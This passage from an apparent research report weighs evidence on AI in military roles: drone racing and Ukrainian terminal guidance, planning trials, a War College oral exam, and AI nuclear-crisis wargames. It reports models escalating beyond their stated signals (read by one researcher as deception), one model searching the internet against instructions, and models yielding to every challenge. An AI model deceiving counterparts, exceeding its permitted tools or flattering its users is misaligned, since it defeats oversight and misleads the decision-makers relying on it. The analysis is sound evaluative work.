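The MonoRace team at Delft University of Technology narrowed the gap in a different way. They could not measure the simulator's errors precisely, so they trained the network on many variations of the simulated drone. In each flight, the training software randomly changed properties such as drag and motor response, typically by up to 40 or 50 per cent. A network that can fly all these variations has a good chance of flying the real drone. During the real drone's fastest lap, the forces on it sometimes differed from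 the basic model by more than 30 per cent, but it stayed under control.

The simulator predicted the drone's finishing times well but its crashes poorly. In simulation, every version of the network completed about 90 per cent of its runs. In reality, the version that won the AI time trial completed five flights out of seven. Violent turns had overloaded its motion sensor, which then gave wildly wrong readings. The team changed the software to replace such readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the remaining three flights succeeded. Similarly, a simulator that models a weapon's movement well may still predict its failure rate poorly if the failures come from its sensors.

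The size of the AI's lead in Abu Dhabi is hard to judge from three knockout heats. Its best official time was 16.59 seconds, while the two human pilots who raced for third place took more than 19. But the official results list no finishing time for any of its three human opponents in their heats against it, or for the AI in the final, so crashes probably mattered as well as speed.

In January 2026 the human champion MinChan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre, by five races to four. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the drone had set the fastest lap of the championship. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early races and flew steadily until it made a mistake. In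 the last race the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

| Race | How the AI drone found its position | Result against human champions |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, June 2022 | Motion-capture cameras around the arena | Faster than all three |
| Swift | Onboard cameras and motion sensor, with motion capture used only in preparation | Won 15 races, lost 10 |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | One onboard camera and a motion sensor | Beat three in a knockout |
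| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | One onboard camera and a motion sensor | Lost 5–4 to one |

These results don't show a steady shift from human to machine dominance. The AI drones were generally faster, but people were better at recovering from trouble. Human pilots could also change how much risk they took depending on the state of the race, whereas Swift did not take its opponent into account and always flew for the fastest time, even when it was far enough ahead to slow down safely.

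### What a race course leaves out

A race course removes most of the uncertainty a pilot would face elsewhere. The gates are easy to see and don't move. In 2025 the teams received maps of the track in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, one of the competing research groups. MonoRace also relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas people can adapt to differently shaped gates without training, as Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge.

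Small changes in the surroundings can cause an AI racing drone to fail. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. When Swift's results appeared, Guido de Croon, who later worked on MonoRace, listed wind, changing light, less clearly marked gates and other drones among the problems still to solve, as Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports.

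AI drones have had particular trouble racing against other drones, even when none was attacking the others. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in a race between four AI drones in April 2025. In another four-drone race in January 2026, two drones hit gates almost immediately and a third flew off course.

In war, opponents would be trying to do that. Unlike a racing drone, an attack drone may also have to determine whether its target is real, whether it is friendly and whether attacking it would be a crime.

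### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest body of evidence on small attack drones. Pilots steer most of them by video, much as human drone racers do. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends or because the enemy jams it.

Autonomous terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can hit the target even if it loses contact with the pilot. Because a person has already found and identified the target, the AI only has to steer, a task close to those it has mastered in racing.

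The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, she reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about 6.7 to 1.3.

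This estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and the improvement depends heavily on the hit rate without AI. In *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (July 2024), Reuters quoted a Ukrainian official who put the hit rate of most units at 30 to 50 per cent and that of new pilots as low as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI would raise hit rates to around 80 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's video-guided drones failed to reach their targets. Going from 10 to 75 per cent would increase the hit rate more than sevenfold, but going from 50 to 75 per cent would increase it by only half. If the best crews received the AI-guided drones first, or used them on easier targets, some of the improvement would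 be due to those differences rather than the software.

Drones can get part of the benefit without AI. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and is immune to radio jamming. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, so the two methods have different weaknesses.

Terminal guidance helps only once the drone is near its target. If jamming cuts the video earlier, the pilot may never find anything to mark. Fog, rain and smoke can hide a target from the camera, and a vehicle that drives behind trees may break the software's lock. The software will also steer into a wooden decoy of a missile launcher as accurately as into a real one. A unit that counted these strikes as hits would report a high success rate while wasting its drones.

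More autonomous drones would have to find and identify targets themselves, which is considerably harder than following a target a person has chosen. Crews cover vehicles with nets, branches and metal cages, so they look unlike the pictures in a training set. Both armies also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so even a system that recognises tanks perfectly may be unable to distinguish one side's from the other's. The published hit rates barely measure this skill, since they mostly describe attacks in which a person chose the target.

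AI's clearest successes, from Heron's simulated F-16 to terminal guidance in Ukraine, came after a person or another system had supplied position data or chosen the target. Evidence that AI can identify targets and cope with surprises is much weaker, although the X-62A's work with real sensors shows that developers are starting to address this gap. Better tests would put AI pilots and drones against opponents who are free to hide, jam and build decoys. They would also count the civilian vehicles, friendly troops and decoys that a system correctly left alone, which a hit rate omits.

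## Can AI plan military operations better than officers?

Terminal guidance steers a drone towards a vehicle that somebody has already chosen. Military planners decide which targets matter, which forces should attack them, in what order, and what to do if the enemy moves first. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides this work into four parts. The first is mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what limits apply. The other three are developing, analysing and choosing courses of action.

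Armed forces keep AI planning systems secret, and Park and colleagues note that few public evaluations cover software that handles the whole planning process. Most published tests cover one part of it, and the most widely reported results are for developing courses of action.

### Matching weapons to targets

The US Air Force tested planning tools in 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, covered only the choice of which available weapon should attack an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews make this choice without AI, and had two weeks to build software to help. The organisers then compared crews using the new software with crews working without it.

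Accounts of the result differ. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gave his account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley gave the official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

| | The general's account | The official account |
|---|---|---|
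| Time to produce options | About eight seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Less than ten seconds |
| Number of options | Ten, against three | 30 times as many as people produced |
| Quality | Not all workable | "On par with human performance" |

The two sets of figures may describe different tools or count options in different ways. In the general's example of a bad option, software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such mistakes may be easy to correct once somebody notices them. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

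More options also take longer to check. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be flawed, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at a minute each. An officer who wanted only one workable option could stop after checking a few, but most of the others would add nothing. Large numbers of options help mainly when software can also rank them reliably.

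### The 97 per cent result

In the DASH-3 trial at Nellis in September 2025, assessors judged 97 per cent of an AI tool's courses of action viable, against 48 per cent of those made by people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes the problems, which included planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve them.

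This compares the best tool's 97 per cent with 48 per cent for the human plans in general. Picking the best of several scores favours the AI even if all the tools are equally good. If six tools each produced 20 plans, and every plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, luck alone would raise the top score to about 91 per cent on average. An effect of this size could not explain a gap of 49 points, but a fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or all the tools against all the teams.

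The people were also working outside their specialty. Most had trained for air operations, and one, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put people under pressure. Officers who handle such problems every week might have produced far more viable plans.

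However, the problems were also new to the software, which received the same 20 or so pages of background as the people did. Unlike the best tools, the people forgot or misremembered some of it. A real crisis can also force officers to deal with unfamiliar equipment at short notice, so better recall is a genuine advantage for AI.

The winning tool had that advantage partly because its developers had prepared the data in advance. The human participants also had to work with unfamiliar, unclassified approximations of classified networks and weapons data. Henley adds in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

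An Air Force lieutenant who used the tools called some of their plans "about 80% solutions", good starting points that still needed work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### From one step to a whole plan

Ohlund's team divides the making of an executable plan into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. Suppose that AI performed every step as well as the best tool performed this one, that each step succeeded or failed independently, and that a single failure ruined the plan. The chance of a sound plan would be:

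0.97<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.67

A tool that is right 97 per cent of the time at each step would therefore produce a bad plan about one time in three. To produce a good plan 97 per cent of the time, it would need to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time at each step.

These assumptions are artificial. By the same calculation, people who succeeded at only 48 per cent of steps would complete about one plan in 14,000, yet military staffs regularly produce usable plans because officers check one another's work and correct mistakes. If reviewers fixed half of the AI's errors, the share of plans it completed would rise from 67 to 82 per cent. Errors can also come in groups. If the software misunderstood the commander's aim at the start, it might get five later steps wrong. For the same overall error rate, there would then be fewer bad plans, but each bad plan would contain more mistakes.

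The other 12 steps may be easier or harder for AI than the one tested in DASH-3. The Air Force cannot estimate the reliability of a complete plan until it has tested those steps too, preferably in sequence, with each step starting from the previous step's output, including any errors.

### Understanding the problem before solving it

The best evidence on newer models concerns mission analysis, the planning step before anyone proposes a course of action. *MA-Bench*, which tests this step, comes mainly from researchers at Scale AI, which makes Donovan, a planning assistant that the US Army has tried in wargames. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote 10 to 12 documents for each, including orders, intelligence reports and the commander's guidance. The documents contain some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures.

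Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words on these crises. Another AI model then graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by the experts. Most items describe something a good brief should contain, and the rest describe specific mistakes. The more important an item, the more points it carries:

score = (points for requirements met − penalties for mistakes made) / total points for all requirements

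A perfect brief would score 1. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 0.574, and got 62 per cent of the items right.

Models did best when they only had to find a fact and worst when they had to draw a conclusion. They met 58 per cent of requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those that the planner had to infer. In one fictional crisis, US forces protect Cuban civilians from their government. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the government's weaknesses and separately called for releasing evidence about the killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power.

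About 60 per cent of the missed requirements were complete omissions, which can be harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. The same brief on Cuba referred to "willing regional partners" although its source named seven governments. A staff needs those names to arrange bases or overflight rights. The briefs also contained about four of the listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

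Newer and larger models generally did better than older or smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.115 more than GPT-5.4. Giving a model more computing effort for reasoning changed its score by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered it. Astra led in hacking but was not the best planner. It made the fewest mistakes but came fifth for the number of requirements it covered, although the differences between models ranked next to each other were too small to be reliable.

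Part of the shortfall comes from the word limit. Astra's score rose by 0.078 without it, so the limit had forced the model to leave out useful points. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter, a problem unrelated to planning skill, cut off every brief the model wrote for one crisis and four of its five briefs for another. A headquarters that relied on such a model could lose its help partway through an operation.

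*MA-Bench* cannot show whether these models plan better than officers, because no officers wrote briefs for it. The researchers explain that each brief would take a planning team a week or more. They asked four qualified planners to grade a sample of the AI briefs, and the planners split two against two on 26 of 190 judgements. Since experts disagree this often about whether a brief meets a requirement, a human team would probably fall short of a perfect score too. Even a few human briefs would show whether 62 per cent is poor, normal or excellent.

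### A Chinese system tested against experienced officers

China's National University of Defense Technology has reported testing an AI command system against five military experts in a simulated beach landing. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim to a paper by a team under Bo Huang, published in March 2026 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The system combines a language model with live battlefield data to support the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The experts had served for an average of 12 years and had studied amphibious warfare.

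The system's main job is to identify what a commander urgently needs to find out. TGRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, reports that in the simulation, enemy reserves did not appear where the system had predicted. The system treated their absence as a warning and recommended sending reconnaissance units, which exposed a possible ambush. Models in *MA-Bench* did worst at this task, meeting 31 per cent of the requirements. A specialised system might be much better at it than a general-purpose model, or the Chinese test might have been easier.

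Press accounts agree that the system brought a 43 per cent gain in speed, but disagree about whether it beat officers or helped them. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that it made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. CW Pakistan reports that it helped the command team act 43 per cent faster than before. The Romanian news site Digi24 gives both versions in *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*. The accounts also disagree about whether the system's 90 per cent accuracy refers to recalling important data while the enemy jammed communications or to picking out relevant information.

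Digi24 and The Defense Post took the story from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. In January 2024 the newspaper reported on another military AI paper from the same Chinese journal, and shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the newspaper had completely misrepresented a vague and badly written article. That dispute is a good reason not to rely on the press accounts for details of the 2026 story, though it doesn't show that the story is wrong.

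TGRT Haber reports that the developers trained the system for coastal landings and have not tested it thoroughly in cities or mountains. It works less well with a new commander because it relies on a record of the commander's past decisions. The results come from the system's own developers, and the press accounts mention no independent scoring. A test with five experts in one type of scenario is too small to show how the system compares with officers in general.

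Even a real gain in speed may matter less than it seems. The 43 per cent refers to the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American military theorist John Boyd in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains an advantage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that the model describes a single decision-maker and leaves out limits on authority and communication between headquarters. Suppose a battalion takes ten minutes to decide and then waits 30 minutes for its brigade's approval. Cutting the battalion's own time by 43 per cent would save 4.3 minutes out of 40, or about 11 per cent.

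### When officers trust a flawed plan

In DASH-2, as in most current proposals for AI planning, people were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Exercises at the US Army War College show how this can fail. They used Donovan when it still ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now but better evidence of how officers react to its advice.

*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long wargame in May 2025 in which players used Donovan, an AI system, for planning. Donovan had obvious weaknesses as a planner. When players asked how long a unit would need to move, for example, it guessed instead of calculating. It also reasoned poorly about geography and couldn't recall earlier work unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for Donovan's licences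 could not pay the developer to fix these problems, so the system did not improve. Connecting a language model to mapping and calculation software would remove much of the need to guess.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025. In one, on 18 July, a team of staff officers played a Pacific wargame. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. After half an hour the players realised that it would not work, yet one of them still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The delay in changing the plan nearly lost them the game.

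On 1 July, Army strategists on a training course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the AI software Donovan never brought it up, but the exercise's lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf see Donovan's omission as a sign that AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise cannot support such a broad claim. Donovan failed as a check on the students' thinking, but because they had overlooked Taiwan too, the exercise doesn't show that it was worse than they were.

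The students also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the one Donovan first recommended. So one exercise had a clear case of deference to AI, but participants in the other moved well away from its advice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Two anecdotes can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If a researcher observed one randomly chosen team and saw it defer to a bad plan, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3 to 100 per cent. Published anecdotes are even weaker evidence of frequency, because people tend to write about striking cases.

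A better experiment would give many teams the same plan with a known error in it. Researchers would tell half the teams that the plan came from AI and the other half that it came from another officer, then count how many in each group found the error. This would separate trust in machines from the tendency to stick with the first plan they see. The experiment would also be worth repeating with newer models, because users may have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

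The War College scheduled another wargame with AI for spring 2026. *MA-Bench* tests newer models on a related task, but it has no human players and so cannot measure deference. Its results do suggest that the risk remains, since current models still write fluent briefs that omit important points.

### Applying methods from games to military plans

Most planning tools with published results are designed to help a staff do its existing work faster. Another approach is to treat a battle as a game and let AI learn to win it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), by a researcher at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a prototype for small-unit leaders. The prototype copies the leader's map and mission into a combat simulator, where an AI-controlled squad can practise the attack.

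Corbett tried this with two squads of about ten soldiers each in a simulated copy of a village used for Army training. The friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad, and learned how by trial and error, as game-playing systems do. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. Corbett used a single computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and allowed at most six hours, because a small unit often has no more time than that to plan.

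Training finished within the limit but did not produce a successful attack. In the basic version, the squad settled into a routine in which it neither killed nor lost anyone. Corbett then tried four variations, such as slower learning or different rewards. Only one inflicted any losses on the enemy, and it did not produce a successful attack either.

The reward scheme may be the cause. The squad could earn 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, or about 9.5 points for killing all ten. But it also earned 0.002 points for each decision that took it closer to the enemy. If it made one decision at each of the 5,000 steps in an attempt, it could earn up to 10 points without firing. The squad's average of 7.75 points with no kills is consistent with this. Corbett gives a more general explanation, that training settled on behaviour that was better than similar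 alternatives and probably missed the best plans.

AGAMOTTO is weak evidence about the limits of AI because the experiment was small. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, used about 700 times as many chip-hours as AGAMOTTO to train the networks that chose its moves, and its chips were built for such work. The experiment is more useful as evidence about training time. Stratego's rules and board never change, so a program trained for a week can play thousands of games. A squad leader faces new ground, a new enemy and often a new task on every mission, and cannot wait a week for software to learn each one.

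Developers could train a system in advance on thousands of different missions, much as the MonoRace team trained its drone on many variations of a simulated drone. Corbett instead proposes starting from the leader's own plan and letting the software improve it. The AI would then not have to discover basic tactics through random movement, but he has not tested this approach yet.

The most direct test of whether AI techniques transfer from games to military planning is the work of Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He led the work on the poker program Libratus and later helped build Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. In CBS News' *Can AI be trusted in warfare?*, Sandholm said his team had never aimed only at poker and had developed "techniques for solving imperfect information games more generally". His company, Strategy Robot, became a Pentagon contractor.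 He declined to comment on whether the principles behind AI poker were being used in the war in Ukraine, but said they did apply to military strategy, operations and tactics in general.

Strategy Robot's AI is due to face human players in the US Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, scheduled to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The simulated battles will include drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to take part. The Marine Corps' announcement says the AI does not follow a script and adjusts its strategy during the game.

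Mindgame could fill a large gap in the evidence because an opponent will try to defeat the AI's plans, whereas DASH-3's assessors only judged whether plans were workable. A clear win for the AI would show that methods developed for poker and board games can also work in a detailed military simulator. Beating volunteers who are new to the software would be much less impressive than beating officers who have used it for years. The AI may also gain an advantage from giving orders faster than people can, so the organisers should report whether they limited its speed.

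The tournament's length could make it especially informative. After their games, players can use a language model to review their decisions and look for ways to improve. If the same people lose in December but win regularly by March, they will probably have found weaknesses that the AI cannot correct by itself. If they keep losing after dozens of games, including in scenarios the AI was not trained on, the case that skill at games carries over to military planning will be much stronger than it is now.

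## Can AI match human judgment in crises, diplomacy and forecasting?

Researchers have tested AI on strategic decisions, such as whether to fight or compromise, by asking experts to grade its answers and by putting it in charge of imaginary states. Neither method shows whether its advice would work in a real crisis. Leaders and diplomats also need to forecast and persuade, and these skills are easier to score because researchers can compare forecasts with what happened and measure whether people change their minds.

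### An oral exam for senior officers

The US Army War College teaches senior officers in a ten-month programme that includes an oral exam. Students know the 12 possible questions in advance, and the examiners choose three. For each, the student speaks for about five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for another ten. The examiners grade how well the student combines ideas from different courses, thinks strategically and communicates. To pass, the student needs at least a B on each of these criteria.

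*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a trial called MilBench, in which four models took the college's exam by voice in February and March 2026. Three panels, with eight examiners in total, questioned every model. All four models passed without receiving any course materials. On the college's 4.333-point scale, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98, equivalent to an A. ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 averaged 3.38 and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28, all equivalent to a B-plus.

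The passes are based on combined grades. ChatGPT's lowest single score was a B-minus, which the college's grading guide counts as unsatisfactory. In one session, ChatGPT also searched the internet, although it had been instructed not to.

All eight examiners knew that they were grading AI, and their expectations may have affected the results. Boyce and colleagues report that one examiner, an occasional user of language models, found the models better than expected, while frequent users rated them below average. John Nagl, a co-author of the article, apparently sat on a panel, and Claude named him as an important thinker on counterinsurgency without being told he was there. Examiners could avoid these problems by grading anonymous transcripts of AI and student exams mixed together.

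Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the test treated each score as independent evidence. Claude's 16 scores came from only three panels, and examiners on the same panel heard the same answers. A standard formula estimates how many independent scores such a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of scores, m is the average number per panel and r is the correlation between scores from the same panel. If r were 0.5, Claude's 16 scores would give about as much information as five independent ones. Claude led on all three panels, so it was probably the best of the four, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

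The examiners noticed that all four models gave up their positions when challenged in follow-up questions. Conceding a real mistake is sensible, but an adviser who agrees with every objection does little to help a commander see that an idea is bad.

Boyce and colleagues say that the exam tests knowledge of strategic ideas, not independent decisions with serious consequences, and that passing does not show the judgment a senior officer needs. A pass doesn't prove a colonel's judgment either, but others can also assess a colonel's long career.

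### Nuclear crises between AI leaders

A simulated crisis is a harder test because a model has to act repeatedly against an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

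Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure how often the models did what they had announced.

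Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases at the middle level and 60 per cent at the high level. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust. Payne interprets the pattern as deliberate deception, in which Claude built trust and then exploited it. The figures alone don't prove this, because a model that announced moderate moves and then reacted strongly when it was losing could produce similar ones.

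The models also predicted their opponents' actions, with mixed accuracy. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. How much an error of that size matters depends on where it falls, because the steps on the scale are uneven. Formal protests are at 3 and all-out conventional war is at 100, while the last step before all-out nuclear war covers 50 points.

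Some predictions failed when they mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2's threats repeatedly went further than its actions. Gemini identified this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random-accident rule escalated to all-out nuclear war.

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95 per cent of games. That figure counts every move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher levels are threats, so actual strikes may have been somewhat less common. Strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

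GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Without a deadline, its most escalatory move in a typical game was to position nuclear weapons closer to the enemy, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it typically escalated to strategic nuclear threats and won six of eight games. The deadline scenarios also described more frightening crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a government that tested the model only in the calmer scenarios would have greatly underestimated how far it could escalate and how often it could win.

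### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Earlier studies also found that language models tend to escalate. Payne writes that Rivera and colleagues (2024) saw this tendency in several models in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That comparison with people is valuable, but the models are now old. The tendency may also extend beyond language models. A policy brief by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

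The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The models' nuclear use therefore partly reflects their ability to find a winning strategy.

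The rules alone can't explain the models' behaviour, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints of nuclear use. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they learn from. Classic books on nuclear strategy explain how to make threats and show resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on opponents believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This is a plausible explanation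 for a general tendency to escalate, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in different scenarios.

Panda and Reddie object more broadly to wargames played only by AI. They see wargames as a way to study how people decide under pressure, so they think games between models can teach researchers about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that such games are more informative about models than about people. But they think the models' behaviour is worth studying because they expect AI to advise leaders.

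League and Dawson tested whether the game itself could be the cause. In their first version, the AI leaders of two nuclear-armed states set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states again resolved the crisis peacefully. In the third version, one side had the explicit goal of settling the border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

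This setup differed from Payne's in two main ways, as the table shows.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested in these studies | Payne: nuclear use in most games |

The top row suggests that the goal caused the difference, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't identify the cause. If a version led to nuclear war half the time, three runs in a row would avoid it by chance one time in eight. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, covering all four combinations in the table.

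If goals turn out to be the cause, the danger would remain, because governments give their advisers goals. A leader who asked an AI system how to settle a dispute on favourable terms would be giving it much the same instruction as in the third version. Developers would then need to test how a model responds to different instructions, as well as whether it seems peaceful without any.

### Skilled reasoning and good decisions

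The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it in terms a scholar of strategy would recognise. They discussed credibility, reputation and the risk that defensive measures would look like preparations for an attack. But they did not always act on good analysis. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated sharply on the same turn.

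Some AI reasoning that looks skilled may just repeat what happened in history. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with AI players, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model could give a convincing explanation for a decision like that without considering the current situation.

Winning a simulated crisis doesn't prove that a model has good judgment, because the result depends on the designers' assumptions and the simulated opponent. In Payne's games, the other side backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. Human leaders might be more frightened and back down more often, or they might panic and strike first. The quality of a model's advice depends on how they would react, which the simulation can't establish.

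Real crises would provide better evidence, but not quickly. Suppose one adviser's recommendations carry a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war in each crisis and another's carry a 5 per cent risk. After ten crises, the first adviser has a 90 per cent chance of having avoided war and the second has a 60 per cent chance. Both would probably have a perfect record, so their records would not reveal that the second was five times as dangerous.

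### A prediction about the limits of AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought AI was especially unlikely to outperform people who worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest".

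One argument is that chance limits performance in some fields, and that trained people are already close to the limit. The outcome of a close election, for example, may depend on events that nobody could foresee, however intelligent. In chess, by contrast, computers can find good moves that people overlook.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this argument precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

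p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Part of a forecaster's expected Brier score comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. For an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, that part is 0.21. A forecast of 65 per cent has an expected score of 0.2125, so even an AI that forecast the true probability would improve on it by only 0.0025. If all questions were like this one, it would take more than 1,300 of them to distinguish the two forecasters reliably.

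People may be much further from the limit on other questions, especially those that require a lot of reading or frequent updates. The disagreement about forecasting is mainly about how close people are to that limit.

### Forecasting against people

In 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. The questions concern real events whose outcomes are unknown when people make their forecasts, so an AI system can't remember the answers. Winning is therefore much better evidence of practical skill than a high mark from an examiner.

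The Cup win does not fully test the prediction, because entrants compete individually and the prediction applies most strongly to teams with tools. Metaculus also rewards forecasters for covering many questions and keeping their forecasts up to date, which a program can do day and night but most people can't. That advantage would be useful to an intelligence agency, but it is not the same as better judgment on a single difficult question. Luck can also affect the results of a short tournament.

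The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test gives the same questions to language models and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It combines the superforecasters' individual forecasts, which usually improves accuracy but is not the same as having a team discuss its answers.

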